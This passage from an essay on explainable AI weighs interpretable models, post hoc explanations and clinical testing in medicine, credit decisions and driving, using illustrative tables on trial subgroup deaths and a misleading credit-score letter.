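People can also misread an interpretable model. In one earlier experiment, people made fewer correct choices when shown the exact weights of a linear model than when shown random bars. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that preparing data for a model can change the meaning or unit of its inputs. A weight for income may then refer to a change of one standard deviation instead of one dollar. People may also mistake a simple curve for a law of nature. A doctor who sees the predicted risk fall as a laboratory value rises may try to raise the value, although the model has learned only a correlation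 between the two.

Babic and colleagues acknowledge that some readers will misunderstand even a regression, but they value interpretable models because people can understand them with reasonable effort. If a doctor misreads such a model, a statistician can use the model itself to show her the mistake. A doctor who perfectly understands a post hoc explanation may still be misled if the explanation is wrong.

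Rudin proposes a rule for some high-stakes decisions that would forbid a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurately interpretable models predict. The milder rule seems easier to enforce, because a regulator wouldn't have to decide when two models are equally good. It would also show how much predictive accuracy users would lose by choosing a readable model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) similarly recommends that developers start with a simple model and measure how much each increase in complexity improves performance. The paper cites an older finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. That may be enough for a store card application, but the missing predictive power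 could be crucial for detecting cancer.

### Testing models without explaining them

Medicine offers good reasons to value results above explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on convincing explanations, meanwhile, have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would prevent breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Researchers also stopped a trial of high-dose beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because people at high risk of lung cancer developed cancer and died more often if they took the supplements.

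Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how safe and effective a medical AI system is in the hands of its users, and to put more weight on clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices. Doctors already prescribe approved drugs without knowing the details of the trials because they trust the regulator. Babic and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations provide only "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how the model works. Requiring explanations could also push developers towards models that are easy to approximate, even if a more complex one would detect more disease. For a network that recognises more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat, for example, they think a correct result matters more than understanding how the network found it.

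Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, share these doubts about explanations for individual patients. As Cinà and colleagues summarise their argument, clinicians often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular case, so they fall back on intuition. But explanations can still help people study a model's general behaviour. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems. This fits the experiments in which heat maps barely improved doctors' diagnoses, since an auditor has time to compare many cases and run further tests.

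Regulators could require clinical trials for AI-based medical devices, as they do for drugs, but they had not usually done so. By 2021, most of these devices had reached the American market through a procedure that requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, usually without a clinical trial. If hospitals gave up explanations before trials became normal, patients would have the protection of neither.

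Critics also object that a model can pass tests on past data because of a shortcut, as the pneumonia model with the asthma rule would have done. Supporters of testing can answer that such a model needs a trial of the decision it will influence.

Even a good trial can miss harm to a small group. For example, a trial might assign 2,000 patients to usual care and 2,000 to care guided by a model. In each half, 100 patients might have a rare condition that the model assesses incorrectly.

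| Patients who die | Usual care | Care guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| With the rare condition (100) | 5 | 20 |
| All others (1,900) | 215 | 160 |
| Total (2,000) | 220 | 180 |

The trial succeeds because the drop from 220 deaths to 180 is statistically significant. But patients with the rare condition die four times as often. Researchers would notice this if they looked at that group, but patients belong to dozens of groups, some of which will show large differences by chance. With an accurate explanation that listed the condition as lowering the risk, researchers would know where to look, preferably before the trial.

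Cinà and colleagues similarly argue that explanations could help researchers reject clinically implausible models before testing them on patients, and identify which characteristics to balance between trial groups. They add that trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients and can soon be out of date. They see testing and explanation as compatible, since a hospital can require both.

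Testing is also difficult in driving because serious faults can be extremely rare. If crashes happen at random, a company would have to drive about 30 million miles without a crash caused by a fault like Cruise's to show with 95% confidence that such crashes happen less than once per 10 million miles. The lower end of Cruise's own estimate was one per 100 million miles, and showing that the rate is below that would take about 300 million miles. Companies therefore also need to simulate dangerous situations. Importance scores might help engineers choose which situations to simulate, but they can't replace the simulations.

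*Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine* (Raghupathi, 2026), a review in the journal *Algorithms*, proposes matching explanations to the task. Hospitals would require comprehensive explanations for high-stakes reasoning, such as planning cancer treatment. Sepsis alerts would include a brief reason for the alarm. Appointment-scheduling software would need only performance checks, and nobody would have to wait for a full explanation during a cardiac arrest.

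The advice on scheduling and emergencies is sensible, but hospitals can't decide whether to show an explanation based on the stakes alone. A wrong explanation does the most harm in the tasks for which Raghupathi wants comprehensive ones, and he finds that current methods struggle to give reasons that are clinically meaningful and can guide action. Hospitals also need to consider whether anyone would act on the explanation and whether that person could tell if it was wrong. For some high-stakes tasks, it may be better for now to show a tested prediction without an explanation.

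### Why a refused applicant is owed reasons

Testing protects people on average, but an applicant who is refused credit wants to know whether the lender was right about her. If 95% of a model's decisions are correct, she can't tell from that figure whether hers is one of them. She needs the reasons to contest a wrong decision. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh similarly defends a right to explanation because people need explanations to stand up for their own interests.

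The comparison with medicine also fails because the tests differ in who runs them and why. A drug trial measures whether patients get better, while a lender tests whether its model predicts defaults, which matters mainly to the lender. A model can pass this test even if it leads the lender to refuse many people who would have repaid. The lender may never find out, because those people never get a loan to repay.

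Even Babic and colleagues make an exception when a model is used to distribute something scarce. If software predicts kidney damage to decide which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, they recommend an interpretable model with procedures and reasons set in advance. They would accept somewhat less accurate predictions in exchange for a fair procedure. A loan isn't scarce in the same way, but a refused applicant can make a similar claim, because the lender has power over her and she can't judge whether it used that power fairly without knowing its rules.

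A right to reasons could harm other applicants if it forced lenders to use less accurate models. If an interpretable model made one more wrong decision per hundred, a lender with 100,000 applicants would make 1,000 more mistakes, including refusing some people who would have repaid. This conflict may be rare in credit, since interpretable models predicted as well as the others in FICO's competition. The conflict is more serious for medical images, where a patient may reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnosis to one that comes with reasons.

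Lenders sometimes also worry that applicants will use the reasons to game the system. Rudin replies that the steps people take to improve a credit score should make them more creditworthy. If people can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, the lender has chosen a poor measure.

Explaining why an applicant was refused credit doesn't settle whether the refusal is justified. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2025) criticises research on medical AI for neglecting this distinction between explanation and justification. A letter that gives "postcode" as the reason may describe the model perfectly without showing that a lender should judge people by where they live. The applicant is also owed a justification, which no method of measuring feature importance can supply.

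### When a simplified explanation is good enough

Hooker and colleagues asked for highly accurate explanations, but people often learn from accounts that are strictly false. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them, but at ordinary pressures it predicts a gas's behaviour well and shows what matters most. The philosopher Will Fleisher defends simplified explanations of AI by comparing them to idealised models in science. If the comparison holds, Rudin's objection that an explanation differs from its model would not be enough to reject the explanation.

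*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, similarly argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' functional understanding of a black box, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions.

Whether a simplification does harm depends on how the reader uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a credit score falls by 0.4 points for each percentage point of card utilisation above 30% and doesn't change below that. A letter that leaves out this threshold tells an applicant who has used 80% of her limit that every 10 percentage points she pays off will add 4 points to her score.

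| Points she needs | Utilisation she aims for | Points she expects | Points she gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 30% | 20 | 20 |
| 28 | 10% | 28 | 20 |

The letter misrepresents the model by describing a bent line as a straight one. This makes no difference to an applicant who needs 12 or 20 points, but one who needs 28 spends money paying off her card and fails again, when the same money might have helped her elsewhere. Adding "until you reach 30%" would make the letter safe for all three applicants without making it much harder to read.

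A simplification is harmless if the reader would act in the same way after seeing the full model. A doctor who only wants to know whether to look at an X-ray again can use a rough heat map, as long as it is rough in the same way for sound and faulty predictions. Leaving the hospital's ward code out of a list of reasons is not harmless if seeing the code would have made the doctor distrust the prediction. An auditor checking whether a model uses race can accept very little simplification, because race may make a small contribution that is easily omitted.

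Engineers know roughly at which pressures and temperatures the ideal gas law fails, and they switch to another equation there. Someone reading a SHAP chart or a heat map explaining an AI model's output usually has no such warning. If a developer has tested an explanation method and can state for which kinds of patients it fails, a doctor can use it much as an engineer uses the gas law. Otherwise, she can't tell whether an explanation is a useful idealisation or a mistake.

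Developers could measure whether a simplified explanation improves functional understanding by asking doctors to predict the model's output for new patients, with and without the explanation. They should report the results for unusual patients separately, because an explanation that works only for typical patients could still look good on average.
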